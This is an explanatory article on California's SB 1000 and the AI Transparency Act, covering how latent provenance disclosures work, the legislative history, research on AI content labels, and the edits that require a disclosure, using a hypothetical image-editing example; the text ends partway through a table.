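# Latent disclosures and provenance data under California SB 1000

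## How a media file can record its origin, and what California required before SB 1000

California Senate Bill 1000 (SB 1000) is a law about the hidden origin information that companies must put into images, video and audio made with generative artificial intelligence (AI). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. It revises the California AI Transparency Act ("the Act"), which the Legislature passed in 2024 and which had been in force for two months. The Act's central requirement is the *latent disclosure*, information inside a media file that software can read but a person does not readily perceive. It records the company and AI system behind the file and when the system made or changed it. A *manifest disclosure* is a label that people can easily see or hear. The Act has never required either disclosure for text.

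A file's *provenance* is where it came from and what has happened to it since. Engineers have three main ways to record it.

### Metadata, signatures and watermarks

Metadata is descriptive information stored in the same file as the picture or sound but separate from it. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1000, gives the example of a photograph whose metadata holds the camera model, the time and date, and the exact location. An AI image generator can write its name and version into the same kind of fields. Metadata has plenty of room, and almost any program can read, rewrite or delete it. Plain metadata contains nothing that would show a reader whether someone has changed or removed any of it.

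A digital signature makes changes to the metadata detectable. The signing software computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from the metadata and usually the picture as well. Changing a single letter or pixel in that data produces a different hash. The software then uses a secret key that only the signer holds to create a signature from the hash, and anyone with the signer's public key can check the signature against the file. If someone has changed the date, for example, the check fails. The Act defines a digital signature as a cryptographic way of identifying who vouches for the signed information, and the definition does not mention detecting changes. A valid signature does not guarantee that the record is true, because a signer can sign false information, and it does not stop anyone from deleting the record and the signature together.

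Software embeds an invisible watermark in the content itself by altering many pixel values or tiny features of a sound. The changes are too small for people to notice, but they form a pattern that a matching detector can find. The pattern remains even if someone deletes the file's metadata. A watermark usually has room for only a short code, not a full record, so the detector's owner may have to look up the rest in a database.

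Suppose someone asks an AI editing program to add a sailboat to a photograph of a harbor, and the program returns a file with all three marks. The owner then crops and brightens the picture in another program. The metadata may well survive, because many programs copy it into the new version, though others drop it. The signature no longer matches, because it covered the picture before the edits. Checking it shows that the file has changed, but not whether someone trimmed the edge or added a second sailboat. An editing program built for signed records can add a new signed entry that continues the history. The watermark will probably survive if its designers planned for cropping, but a heavier edit could still destroy it.

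A friend takes a screenshot of the harbor picture. The friend's phone saves what the screen displays as a new file with new metadata. The old metadata and the signature are lost, and without a signature there is no failed check to warn anyone. The screenshot looks to software like a picture that never had an origin record. Only the watermark can survive, because it is in the pixels.

How much provenance data survives re-uploading depends on the website. A site that stores the file unchanged preserves all of it. Many sites compress pictures to save space and discard the metadata and signature in the process, leaving only the watermark, if it survives the compression.

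The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave lawmakers a bleaker account of watermarks. It said that common screenshot tools, compression software and editing programs such as Photoshop can strip them "relatively easily". It also described a forgery in which someone feeds a genuine photograph into an AI system that returns it unchanged except for a watermark, so the real picture passes for a fake. This is a real weakness of any mark that means "an AI system made this". The claim about stripping deserves less weight. The committee's analysis of the original bill two years earlier, *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), contains the same sentences, including the remark that watermarking "is in its infancy", so they are not evidence of what watermarks could withstand in 2026.

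### The first law and its delay

The Act began as SB 942, a bill by State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park. The committee's 2024 analysis described it as part of a larger plan in which AI companies would label artificial content, makers of recording devices would label real content, and large online platforms would then have to display both kinds of label. SB 942 dealt only with the AI companies. Industry associations including TechNet, NetChoice and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The bill became law on 19 September 2024 as Chapter 291 of that year's statutes, according to CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024).

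Under the original text, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the duties fell on a "covered provider": a person who creates, codes or otherwise produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. Such a provider had to

- make available a free "AI detection tool" with which anyone could check whether the provider's system had created or altered a file;
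- offer users the option of a visible or audible label;
- include a latent disclosure in the images, video and audio that its system created, whether or not the user wanted one.

The latent disclosure had to convey the provider's name, the name and version number of the system, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It could either contain these details or link to a permanent website that did. A provider who licensed its system to another company had to require that company by contract to keep the disclosure working, and had to revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled it. Each violation carried a $5,000 penalty, and each day counted as a new violation. These rules were to take effect on 1 January 2026.

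On 13 October 2025, less than three months before that date, Newsom signed AB 853, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. The announcement from the Governor of California (2025) lists it among the bills that he signed with a separate message. AB 853 moved the start to 2 August 2026 and enacted the rest of the 2024 plan. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users must look for standard-format provenance data in the content they distribute and let users inspect it. From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to place the required disclosures. The rules for makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders cover devices that they first produce for sale in the state from 1 January 2028.

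Under the statute, the Act took effect on Sunday, 2 August 2026, though some sources give 1 August. Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) uses the earlier date. KQED's *California Leads US With New AI Transparency Law* uses both, saying that the law takes effect on Saturday and that anyone can use the tools from 2 August. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reports that California timed the start to coincide with European Union regulators. At a press conference the day after the Act took effect, Becker compared the new disclosures to a "nutrition list" of what went into a piece of content.

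### SB 1000 in the Legislature

By then Becker had been trying for six months to change the law he had written. He introduced SB 1000 on 9 February 2026 and, according to the committee analyses, aimed to update the Act before it took effect in August. The bill carried an urgency clause, which lets a law take effect on signature instead of the following January but requires a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 of 40 votes in the Senate.

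SB 1000 met little opposition in the legislature. The bill history kept by CalMatters (2026), a California news organization, shows that the Senate passed it by 33 to 1 on 19 May. The Assembly passed it by 72 to 0, but not until 25 August, more than three weeks after the old version of the Act had come into force. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments on 27 August without a dissenting vote (the history lists the count once as 40 to 0 and once as 39 to 0). Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, and it became Chapter 861 of the Statutes of 2026. His announcement, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), lists the strengthening of the Act separately from a new ban on deleting digital watermarks, which indicates that the ban is not part of SB 1000.

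Because of the late finish, providers spent 59 days under rules that the Legislature was about to replace. Under SB 1000, a suit that a public lawyer filed during those weeks cannot continue if the revised Act allows the conduct at issue. This clause does not address suits filed after 30 September over a provider's conduct in August or September.

Becker amended the bill in March, June and August, reversing course on some provisions more than once. The clearest example is assistive technology, such as a synthetic voice for someone who cannot speak. The February text exempted certain accessibility products, and the March text dropped the exemption. In June, Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, warned that labeling such a voice could misrepresent a person's own words as synthetic and reveal a disability. Becker feared that bad actors would abuse a full exemption, so the June text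 instead required the latent disclosure to identify assistive systems. The final law postpones that requirement to 2029, exempts the systems altogether until then, and sets a $50,000 penalty for falsely claiming to make one. The committee analyses from April and June therefore describe earlier versions of the bill.

### Why Becker reopened the law

Becker's first reason, given in a statement that the committees reprinted in successive analyses, was that the technology had changed since 2024 and the Act no longer accurately described the leading methods of embedding provenance. The statement does not name those methods or the wording he considered inaccurate. SB 1000's opening findings similarly call for legislation that is "adaptive and technologically agnostic".

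He also argued that some marking methods were too new to be robust. Compressing a file, adding noise, changing the file type or attaching a false mark (spoofing) could defeat them. He was also worried that visible labels may lead people to assume anything unlabeled is authentic. SB 1000 drops the duty to offer visible labels.

Becker's most concrete complaint was that the two earlier bills did not match. AB 853 requires platforms to read provenance data only if it follows "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body", but SB 942, according to Becker, did not require AI providers to write their data that way. A provider could therefore use its own format to mark every file as the law required, and no platform would have to read the mark or show it to anyone.

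Becker overstated this a little, because the 2024 text did require a disclosure "consistent with widely accepted industry standards". That still left a gap, since "consistent with" is loose and an industry can accept a practice that no standards body has published. A company could have defended a private watermark under the first wording while a platform ignored it under the second.

In the longer version of the statement, printed in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), Becker argued for dropping the one-million-user threshold. He reasoned that adding standard provenance data costs little compared with developing a model, so small developers can afford it too. The committee added that the change would apply to people who download and modify an open-source system.

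No organization registered outright opposition. TechNet, which had opposed SB 942, said it would support the bill if Becker amended it further. Its requests included an exemption for business customers. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy also took a "support if amended" position, but it wanted to keep the visible label.

### What SB 1000 changed

The table compares the Act as amended by AB 853 with the chaptered text of SB 1000. A client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), covers most of the same changes.

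| Subject | Removed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered providers | Threshold of one million monthly users | Public accessibility in California | None |
| Visible label | Duty to offer users the option | None | None |
| Latent disclosure | Definitions of "latent" and "manifest" | Provider's name, system's name and version, time and date, unique identifier | Whether the system created or altered the content; from 2029, whether it is mainly assistive technology |
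| Small edits | None | None | List of eight "minor modifications" that do not trigger the duty |
| Provenance data | Definition based on the data's purpose; the term "personal provenance data" | Definition of "system provenance data" | Definition based on standard formats |
| Checking tool | The name "AI detection tool" | Free access; checks by upload or web link | The name "disclosure verification tool"; option to rely on a third party's tool; output of personal information with consent |
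| Licensees | Required contract term; compulsory revocation within 96 hours | Provider's duty to act on known noncompliance | Choice of termination or notice within 72 hours; 96 hours for the licensee to respond; reports to the Attorney General |
| Exemptions | Television, streaming, movies and "interactive experiences" | Video games without user-generated content | Assistive technology, until 2029 |
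| Penalties | Separate action against licensees who keep using a revoked system | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | $50,000 for falsely presenting a system as assistive technology |

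## Hidden disclosures and visible labels

The 2024 version of the Act defined a "manifest" disclosure as one "easily perceived, understood, or recognized by a natural person" (a human being, as opposed to a company) and a "latent" disclosure as one "present but not manifest". For example, the words "Made with AI" were a manifest disclosure in a caption across the bottom of a picture and a latent one in the picture's metadata.

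The word "or" made the definition of "manifest" broad, because a mark only had to be easy to perceive to meet it. For example, anyone can see a square barcode in the corner of an AI image, even though nobody can read it without a phone. The barcode would therefore have been manifest and could not have been latent. It would not have qualified as the Act's visible label either, because that label had to identify the content as AI-generated and be "understandable to a reasonable person".

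SB 1000 deletes the definitions of "latent" and "manifest" but keeps the term "latent". The chaptered text, which CalMatters reproduces, still requires covered providers to include "a latent disclosure", and the 2025 rules for cameras and phones use the same words. The Assembly committee's June analysis lists the deletion without explaining it. It was probably a cleanup, because without the visible-label option, no duty in the Act used the word "manifest", and the definition of "latent" made no sense on its own.

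A court interpreting "latent" today would probably start from its ordinary meaning, "hidden" or "not apparent", which is close to the old definition. The bill's findings also still contrast "manifest and latent provenance information". Nothing in the committee analyses suggests that lawmakers struck out the definition to change the meaning, though a provider might argue that removing it implies a change. The requirement that the disclosure work with the provider's verification tool narrows the meaning further, because software must be able to read the disclosure.

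### Three borderline marks

Some websites show a small icon when a viewer moves the cursor over a picture. The website usually draws the icon itself, so a downloaded copy of the picture doesn't include it. If the site took the icon's information from the file's metadata, the metadata is the latent disclosure and the icon only displays it. If the file contains no such information, the provider has not put a disclosure "in" the image, whether or not an icon that appears only on hover counts as latent.

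An audio generator could mark its output with a tone too high for people to hear. If the tone carries the required details or a link to them, it is a latent disclosure under both the 2024 definition and the ordinary meaning of "latent". However, many teenagers can hear tones that their parents cannot. The 2024 definition depended on what people "easily" perceive, so a faint whine that a few young listeners notice would probably still have been latent. SB 1000 removes the word "easily", which makes the status of such a tone less clear. A very high tone is a poor choice anyway, because common audio compression discards the highest frequencies and the Act requires a disclosure that is extraordinarily difficult to remove.

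The hardest case is a visible logo that also carries hidden data. Suppose a provider prints its logo in the corner of every image and imperceptibly varies the logo's pixels to encode the system's name, the time and an identifier. Under the 2024 text, a city attorney could have called the whole mark manifest because it was easy to see. The provider could have answered that the logo and the data inside it were separate. That answer is stronger now that the statute no longer defines "latent" as the opposite of "manifest". However, cropping out the corner removes both the logo and the data. A careful provider would spread the data across the whole image and treat the logo as an extra.

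### The option that SB 1000 removed

Under the 2024 text, the user, not the provider, decided whether to include a visible label. Someone making a fake video to deceive people could decline. Honest users also had a reason to decline. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how social media platforms label AI content under European Union law, cites studies in which labeled posts drew less engagement. Giving users this choice would probably have left much AI content without a visible label.

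SB 1000 removes the duty to let users choose whether to include a visible label. A provider can still put one on every picture, leave the decision to users or do neither. The bill also removes the old standards for the label, so a small or faint one doesn't violate the Act.

Other California laws can still require a visible notice. The Assembly committee mentioned AB 2355, a 2024 law requiring clear disclosures on AI-altered campaign materials. The platform rules that begin in January 2027 will shift much of the work of informing viewers from AI companies to platforms.

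### The case for removing it

One argument against visible labels is that they are easy to forge and remove. A California Senate committee reported in April that people had raised concerns that such labels would be "easy to spoof" and could confuse users. Cropping can remove a caption from the edge of a picture, and any editing program can add the same caption to a genuine photograph. Viewers can't check a caption the way software can check a signed record. A forged label would also influence viewers. In two online experiments with political images, reported in *It Works When It Works*, an AI label made people think humans had been less involved in creating an image, whether or not AI had made it.

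However, dropping the option does little to prevent forgery, because a forger can still type "AI-generated" across a real photograph without using the provider's label. At most, people may give a fake label less weight if genuine ones are rare.

ForensicVB LLC, which wrote to the Senate committee in support of the bill, applied the argument to investigations of child sexual abuse. It warned that an AI label, accurate or not, can create doubt at the start of an investigation and delay decisions about which cases are urgent. It also cited unidentified reports that offenders on the dark web were labeling real abuse material as AI-generated so that investigators would turn to other files. This is the most serious harm anyone raised against visible labels, but offenders add those labels themselves, and SB 1000 does not stop them. The letter is a good reason for investigators not to set a file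 aside because of a caption, but a weaker reason to remove the visible label option from AI products. People can also forge hidden marks, so those can mislead investigators too.

TechNet praised the June version of the bill for "prioritizing latent disclosures over unfeasible manifest labeling requirements", but the passage that the Assembly committee printed does not explain why TechNet considered those requirements unfeasible. Adding a label is feasible. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta may put an "Imagined with AI" mark on pictures that people make with its tools and share directly. Making the label permanent is much harder, because a caption at the edge can be cropped out and a caption across the middle spoils the picture. The 2024 text did ask for a label that was "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to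 remove", but only as far as was technically feasible, so it already allowed for this difficulty.

In SB 1000's findings, the Legislature also argued that "conflicting manifest and latent provenance information" damages trust in the content and in the people or institutions it shows. Suppose a news agency's photograph contains a signed record from the camera, and someone pastes "AI-generated" across it. A reader who checks the file will see that the label contradicts the record, and may distrust the label, the record and the agency.

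The evidence for this is indirect. Most of the participants Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked expected users to lose trust in a labeling system if they learned of its mistakes, even rare ones. Yet people in the same survey kept relying on labels when a third of the posts were mislabeled, perhaps because they could not spot the errors. In that group, 72% thought some AI images had lacked a label, compared with 67% of people who saw only correct labels. A conflict between a visible label and a hidden record would be easier to find, at least for someone who looked for it. Even so, the survey supports generating visible labels from the hidden record, so that the two agree, as much as it supports having no visible labels.

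Senator Becker argued that visible labels create a "binary signal" that leads people to take unlabeled content as authentic and labeled content as suspect, whether or not either inference is justified. Experiments can test this part of the case most directly.

### The reply, and Washington's law

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) answered that visible labels remain the most accessible way for consumers to learn quickly where content came from. It thought their usefulness outweighed the risk of misleading people "in the vast majority of use cases". The point about access is strong, because without a label or a platform notice, a viewer has to suspect the picture, find the right checking tool and submit the file or a link to it. A visible label also survives a screenshot, unlike metadata.

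CITED's other supporting point was mistaken. It said it was encouraged that Washington State had adopted House Bill 1170, which it described as mirroring California's Act, including visible labels. That description fit the version that Washington's House passed by 56 to 37 on 13 February 2026. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026) shows that the state Senate then removed the visible-label option, the detailed latent disclosure, the free checking tool and the definitions of "latent" and "manifest". The House accepted the amended bill on 11 March, and Governor Bob Ferguson approved it on 24 March, almost three weeks before the hearing for which California's Senate committee printed CITED's letter.

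The final law, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), takes effect on 1 February 2027. It requires provenance data in images, video and audio that a provider's system creates or materially alters. The data must let a user assess whether that system was involved, but the law does not list required details as California's does. It covers only systems with more than one million monthly users that are open to consumers for personal use, and it requires what is "commercially and technically reasonable". Providers must make the data difficult to remove, and using a commonly supported standard, such as the C2PA specification for signed origin records, automatically meets that requirement. The law does not use the word "latent", whose meaning is unclear in California's law.

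During the House hearings, opponents raised free-speech concerns and argued that removable watermarks would give people a false sense of security. They also complained that Washington was copying a law that California was already reconsidering. Both states dropped the visible-label option within the same year, so CITED could not use Washington as a precedent for keeping it.

### How labels change what viewers believe

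Good experimental evidence supports one half of Becker's "binary signal", the claim that people treat labeled content as suspect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments with misleading AI-generated images. Labels reduced participants' belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other, and reduced their willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and researchers commonly call an effect of 0.2 small.)

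Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), found a drop of similar size among 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw twelve posts, six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures and six with genuine news photographs, and judged whether the events had really happened. One group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, and a third group saw "Misleading" instead. Both labels made the AI pictures seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations on average.

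That suspicion is useful when an image is meant to deceive, but harmful when the claim beside it is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed their survey to separate these two situations. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts that paired AI and human-made images with true and false claims in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw a mixture of correct and incorrect labeling.

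Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it did not. Labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, the groups that saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They averaged 0.41 on a standard measure of this ability, compared with 0.47 without labels, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The researchers concluded that people used the label as a shortcut for "false" instead of thinking harder about the claim.

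The harm to true claims may be rarer in practice than in the survey. The researchers could not find enough true posts with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true. Most news agencies do not yet illustrate their articles with realistic AI pictures. But the effect is not limited to one set of captions. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents in total, that labels reduced belief in political posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

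Evidence is weaker for the other half of Becker's argument, that people take unlabeled content for real. In the German experiment, seeing labels on some pictures made the unlabeled ones seem more authentic, but only by roughly 0.05 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as the labels reduced belief. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labeling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw labels on AI images were more likely to believe false claims that came with ordinary photographs. Those photographs needed no AI label, but participants seem to have taken its absence as a sign that the claims were true.

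*It Works When It Works* is the main evidence on the other side. Its second experiment found only "limited evidence" that labeled images make later unlabeled ones seem human-made, and labels did not change whether people thought an image was truthful. The effect on unlabeled content probably exists but is small for any one image. It could still matter in a feed where unlabeled posts greatly outnumber labeled ones.

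Several of these samples are made up of volunteers from online panels, who may differ from the public. The German participants were 31 years old on average, and 84.5% were in the highest schooling category. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) avoided this problem by using a random sample of British adults. It too found that people thought an article was less accurate if it had an AI label, but the label's other effects were limited. The experiment used text, which California's disclosure rules do not cover. Results for text are also mixed. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy, which moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Among those who saw a label naming an AI or a human author, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change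 how much the arguments persuaded people or how accurate they seemed.

Another difficulty for CITED's case for accessible labels is that people can still be influenced by something they know is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes three experiments in which people watched a fake video of someone appearing to admit guilt. A specific warning beforehand that the video was a deepfake reduced its effect, but the video still influenced judgments of guilt, even among viewers who said they believed the warning. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two more experiments in which a specific warning only partly reduced the effect. People may also forget where a picture came from. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news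 article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, some with a credit or label and some without. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and participants were poor at recalling the picture's origin afterwards.

Even so, 75.7% of the participants who had seen labels in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues said they would like them on real social media, while 13.5% were against them.

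None of these experiments shows that a hidden disclosure protects viewers better. Viewers who cannot see a disclosure get no warning from it, though they also won't take a fake for genuine because the disclosure is missing. Once platforms start to display origin information in 2027, viewers will again see notices on some AI content but not the rest, because some files will have lost their records. WITNESS, a civil society organization that works on video and audio evidence, warned of a similar mixture in its *Statement of Support for SB 1000 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2026) if companies that license AI systems could strip out the disclosures. It expected people to learn that "markings are not a reliable signal". Participants in the experiments by Höltervennhoff and colleagues instead relied on the labels too much.

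## When a disclosure is required and what it must say

SB 1000 requires a hidden disclosure in content that an AI system edits, as well as content it creates. The 2024 text required one in images, video and audio "created by" a provider's system, while the new text covers content "created or altered, except by minor modification". A company whose software only edits pictures could argue that the old duty did not apply to it, but it is exempt from the new duty only if the edit is one of eight the Act lists.

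Suppose a company called Fernhill runs an image generator, another called Brightwater sells an AI photo editor, and anyone in California can use both. On 10 October 2026, ten days after SB 1000 took effect, a user named Dana asks Fernhill's system for a realistic picture of a crowded night market. She crops the picture, and two days later she uses Brightwater's editor to remove a man from the foreground. Fernhill must put a disclosure in the original picture because its system created it. The new wording determines whether the crop and the removal need disclosures.

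### From "created" to "created or altered"

The text that the California Legislature passed in 2024 was inconsistent about edited content. The visible-label option and the checking tool covered content that a system had "created or altered", but the clause on hidden disclosures used only the word "created". Yet that clause also required the disclosure to give the time of the content's "creation or alteration", which makes little sense if edited content never needed a disclosure.

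A city attorney could have used that detail to argue that the duty covered edits too. An editing company had the stronger argument, because courts usually assume that a legislature has a reason for using two words in one clause and only one of them in the next. If Dana had used Brightwater's editor in September 2026, while the old text was in force, Brightwater could have defended leaving the picture unmarked even if the company had several million users.

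The February and March drafts, which CalMatters reproduces, kept "created by" in the main clause. Becker fixed this on 9 June with an amendment that added "or altered, except by minor modification" to that clause and deleted "AI-generated" before "image". The duty now extends to "any image" that the system alters, including a genuine photograph.

The disclosure duty still does not cover text. The Act's definition of a generative AI system mentions text, but lawmakers removed the word from the provisions that impose obligations, as LexBlog points out. A recipe written by a chatbot therefore needs no disclosure, but a recording of a synthetic voice reading it does. Charts are less clear. A system that writes the code for a chart has produced text, but one that also runs the code and returns a picture has arguably produced an image.

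### The eight minor modifications

An AI system can make any of these edits without triggering the duty:

- changes to brightness, contrast or color;
- sharpening, which makes edges look crisper;
- saturating, which makes colors more intense;
- file resizing;
- scaling, which makes a picture larger or smaller;
- cropping, which cuts away the edges of a picture;
- conversion to another file format, such as from PNG to JPEG;
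- "denoising and removal of background noise in audio".

The exception matters only when a generative AI system makes the edit. If Dana crops her picture with a crop feature in Fernhill's AI system, the exception applies, so the crop requires no new disclosure. If she uses the ordinary crop tool on her phone, that crop requires no new disclosure either, because the Act does not apply to that step.

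The list is also closed, because the Act says that a minor modification "means" one of these edits, not that it "includes" them. It omits rotating a picture, blurring it, shortening a video and turning up the volume of a recording. Read literally, the Act requires a disclosure even when an AI system only turns a photograph the right way up. A provider could reply that ordinary code in its app, not the generative system, turned the photograph. That answer is reasonable for a simple rotate button but weaker if the user typed "straighten this" and an AI model produced the new version.

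Other laws test how significant an alteration is instead of listing edits. Washington's new law covers content that a system "materially alters", and California's rules for online platforms refer to content that a system "substantially altered". A list is easier for software to apply, because an editing program can record that it ran a crop but cannot reliably determine whether the crop was significant. But under a list, what an edit is called can matter more than how it changes the content.

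In April, the Senate privacy committee listed nine minor modifications, including "resampling". It also printed a letter from the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which broadly agreed with the exception but wanted more specific descriptions of the editing techniques "to avoid ambiguity". The June amendments removed "resampling" and added "file" before "resizing" and "format conversions". The committees did not explain these changes in their analyses or connect them to the letter.

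Resampling normally means recalculating a picture's pixels, or a recording's sound samples, for a different size or rate. Ordinary scaling involves resampling, so deleting the word can hardly mean that such scaling no longer counts as minor. But "sampling" also refers to the step in which many AI models generate an output, so keeping "resampling" might have let a provider treat a newly generated version of a picture as a minor edit. That would have been a good reason to drop the word, though it may not have been Becker's reason.

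Adding "file" to "resizing" made that item less clear. It could now mean reducing the number of bytes in a file, which is compression, or still mean changing a picture's dimensions. Since "scaling" already covers dimensions, reading it as compression gives each item a separate meaning.

The Assembly committee's hearing on 16 June did not clarify the list. No member asked a question about the bill, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The only witness, a lobbyist for Google and Adobe, supported the bill and hoped it would pass before the old rules took effect.

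### Edits that test the list

It can be hard to say whether enlarging a picture counts as "scaling". When ordinary software doubles a picture's width, it calculates the new pixels from their neighbors, so the result is bigger but blurry. An AI upscaler adds plausible detail based on the pictures in its training data. It might turn a blurred license plate into a sharp one with the wrong digits.

The provider has the better argument from the text, because the exception does not limit the method of "scaling." The exception concerns edits by generative AI systems, so lawmakers must have expected some AI scaling to qualify. A public lawyer could answer that a system that invents digits on a license plate has done more than scale the picture. That answer fits the purpose the Senate committee described, which was to keep "more minor AI alterations" from triggering the Act, because changing a license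 plate is not minor. Until a court decides, a provider that sells upscaling for faces or documents takes a risk by leaving the results unmarked.

Colorizing an old black-and-white photograph fits the list more easily, since it changes color and can leave every shape in place. The system still has to infer the colors, and the wrong color on a uniform could make a soldier appear to belong to a different army. Many restoration tools also repair scratches and torn corners while they add color. Filling in a missing corner is not on the list, so a photograph that a tool has both colorized and repaired needs a disclosure.

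A crop can change what a picture means without adding anything to it. Suppose an AI editor crops a photograph of two men fighting so that only one man's raised fist remains. Cropping is on the list of exempt edits whatever its effect, so the editor's provider has no duty to disclose it. This gap is small, because a person can make the same crop in ordinary software, and a disclosure naming the AI editor would not show viewers the second man.

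The item on denoising is ambiguous because "in audio" could describe both halves of the phrase or only the second. Courts often apply a trailing phrase only to the words next to it. On that reading, all denoising is minor, including removing grain from a dark photograph. That reading is somewhat stronger, because applying "in audio" to both halves would make "denoising" nearly redundant, since denoising a recording already means removing its background noise. With a very dark photograph, though, a generative system may invent much of the texture, which raises the same problem as upscaling.

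Removing a person and generative fill, in which the user selects an area and the system generates new content for it, are not on the list. Both require a disclosure, however small the area. Brightwater would have to include one even if Dana had asked it only to remove a speck of dust. If the man in her picture had been standing at the edge, she could have cropped him out without requiring a new disclosure, but he was in the middle, so the system had to generate the stalls and pavement behind him.

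A provider can avoid these questions by adding a disclosure after every edit, since the exception does not forbid one. But this has a drawback for honest users. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that AI labels made people less likely to believe true claims. If a platform displayed the disclosure, people could also be less likely to believe a news photograph that an AI tool had only sharpened.

### The original disclosure after a crop

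Dana's crop requires no new disclosure, but the Act does not specify what should happen to the one Fernhill already put in the picture. WITNESS (2026) raised this problem in its letter of 17 August because cropping breaks the signature on Content Credentials, the origin records made to the C2PA specification. WITNESS reviewed records on major platforms and found that editing a file without replacing its record was one of the most common ways files lost their provenance.

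WITNESS proposed that a provider's system generate an "updated disclosure" whenever it performed or enabled a minor modification on marked content. The new disclosure would record the edit and keep a link to the original, as far as technically feasible. The Legislature amended the bill four days later without adding this.

The proposal would not have helped if Dana cropped the picture with her phone's ordinary software, because it covered only generative AI systems, but it would have mattered if she used Fernhill's own crop feature. Even without the proposal, Fernhill would be unwise to let that feature remove the disclosure. The Act requires the original disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", and Fernhill would struggle to show that it met that standard if its own crop button removed the disclosure. Fernhill could argue that cropping is exempt, but the exemption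 concerns when a new disclosure is necessary, not how long the original must last.

### What the disclosure must convey

Fernhill's disclosure must give the company's name, the AI system's name and version information, the time and date, a unique identifier, and, as the only new requirement, whether the system created or altered the content.

SB 1000 slightly changed the version requirement, from a version number in the 2024 text to "version information," although Morrison Foerster lists this item as unchanged. The new phrase suits companies that update a system continuously without numbering each update. The Act sets no minimum level of detail, so "October 2026 release" would probably be enough.

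The time and date need a time zone to be useful. Dana's picture dates from 6:40 p.m. on 10 October in California, which is 1:40 a.m. on 11 October in Coordinated Universal Time, the standard that many computer systems use. The Act does not mention time zones. It also does not specify which time an editor should record when a user makes twenty changes over an hour and saves the file once.

The Act also does not specify what the unique identifier identifies. Since other items already name the provider and the system, it presumably identifies the individual picture or recording. Fernhill could use it to find its own record of the picture and perhaps Dana's account, although the Act does not require the disclosure to name her.

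In its final wording, the new item requires the disclosure to say whether "the GenAI system created or altered the content". The February and March drafts used "the content is generated or modified by artificial intelligence". Either wording could be read as requiring only a yes or no, but the answer would always be yes, because a disclosure is required only when the system has created or altered the content. The item is useful only if the disclosure states which of the two happened.

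It can be hard to decide whether a system has created content or altered it. If someone uploads a photograph of a dog and asks for an oil painting of it, the system could be said to have altered the photograph or created a painting. The same question arises when a system generates a video from a single still. The answer could determine whether a disclosure was necessary under the 2024 text, but under SB 1000 it affects only the information in the disclosure, so a mistake matters less.

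The distinction also makes the forgery described by the Assembly committee less effective. In that forgery, someone runs a genuine photograph through an AI system to get an AI mark on it. If the system returns the photograph unchanged or changes only its format, the Act does not require a mark. If the system adds one anyway, "altered" is less misleading than "created", although a viewer might still distrust the photograph.

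The required items do not include the user's instructions or what the system changed. Brightwater's disclosure could therefore be identical whether its editor removed a speck of dust or replaced a politician's face.

### Disclosure through a link

A provider can put all these details in the file or convey them "through a link to a permanent internet website". SB 1000 kept this option from the 2024 text. A link helps where space is limited, as in an invisible watermark.

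The link has to lead to a record for Dana's picture, not just to Fernhill's home page, because the time and the identifier differ from one picture to the next. Fernhill must therefore keep a record for every picture it marks this way.

The Act does not define "permanent" or specify who must maintain the website if the company closes. If Fernhill shut down in 2030 and its web address lapsed, the link in Dana's picture would stop working or open the site of whoever bought the address next. A disclosure that contains the details itself avoids this problem. Fernhill could use both methods, with the full details in the metadata and a link in the watermark as a backup.

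### The second provider's disclosure

On 12 October, Dana uploads the cropped picture to Brightwater's editor, which removes the man and fills the gap. Brightwater must now make its own disclosure.

| Step | New disclosure required? | What it must convey |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhill's system makes the picture, 10 October | Yes | Fernhill; the system's name and version; 10 October, 6:40 p.m.; an identifier; "created" |
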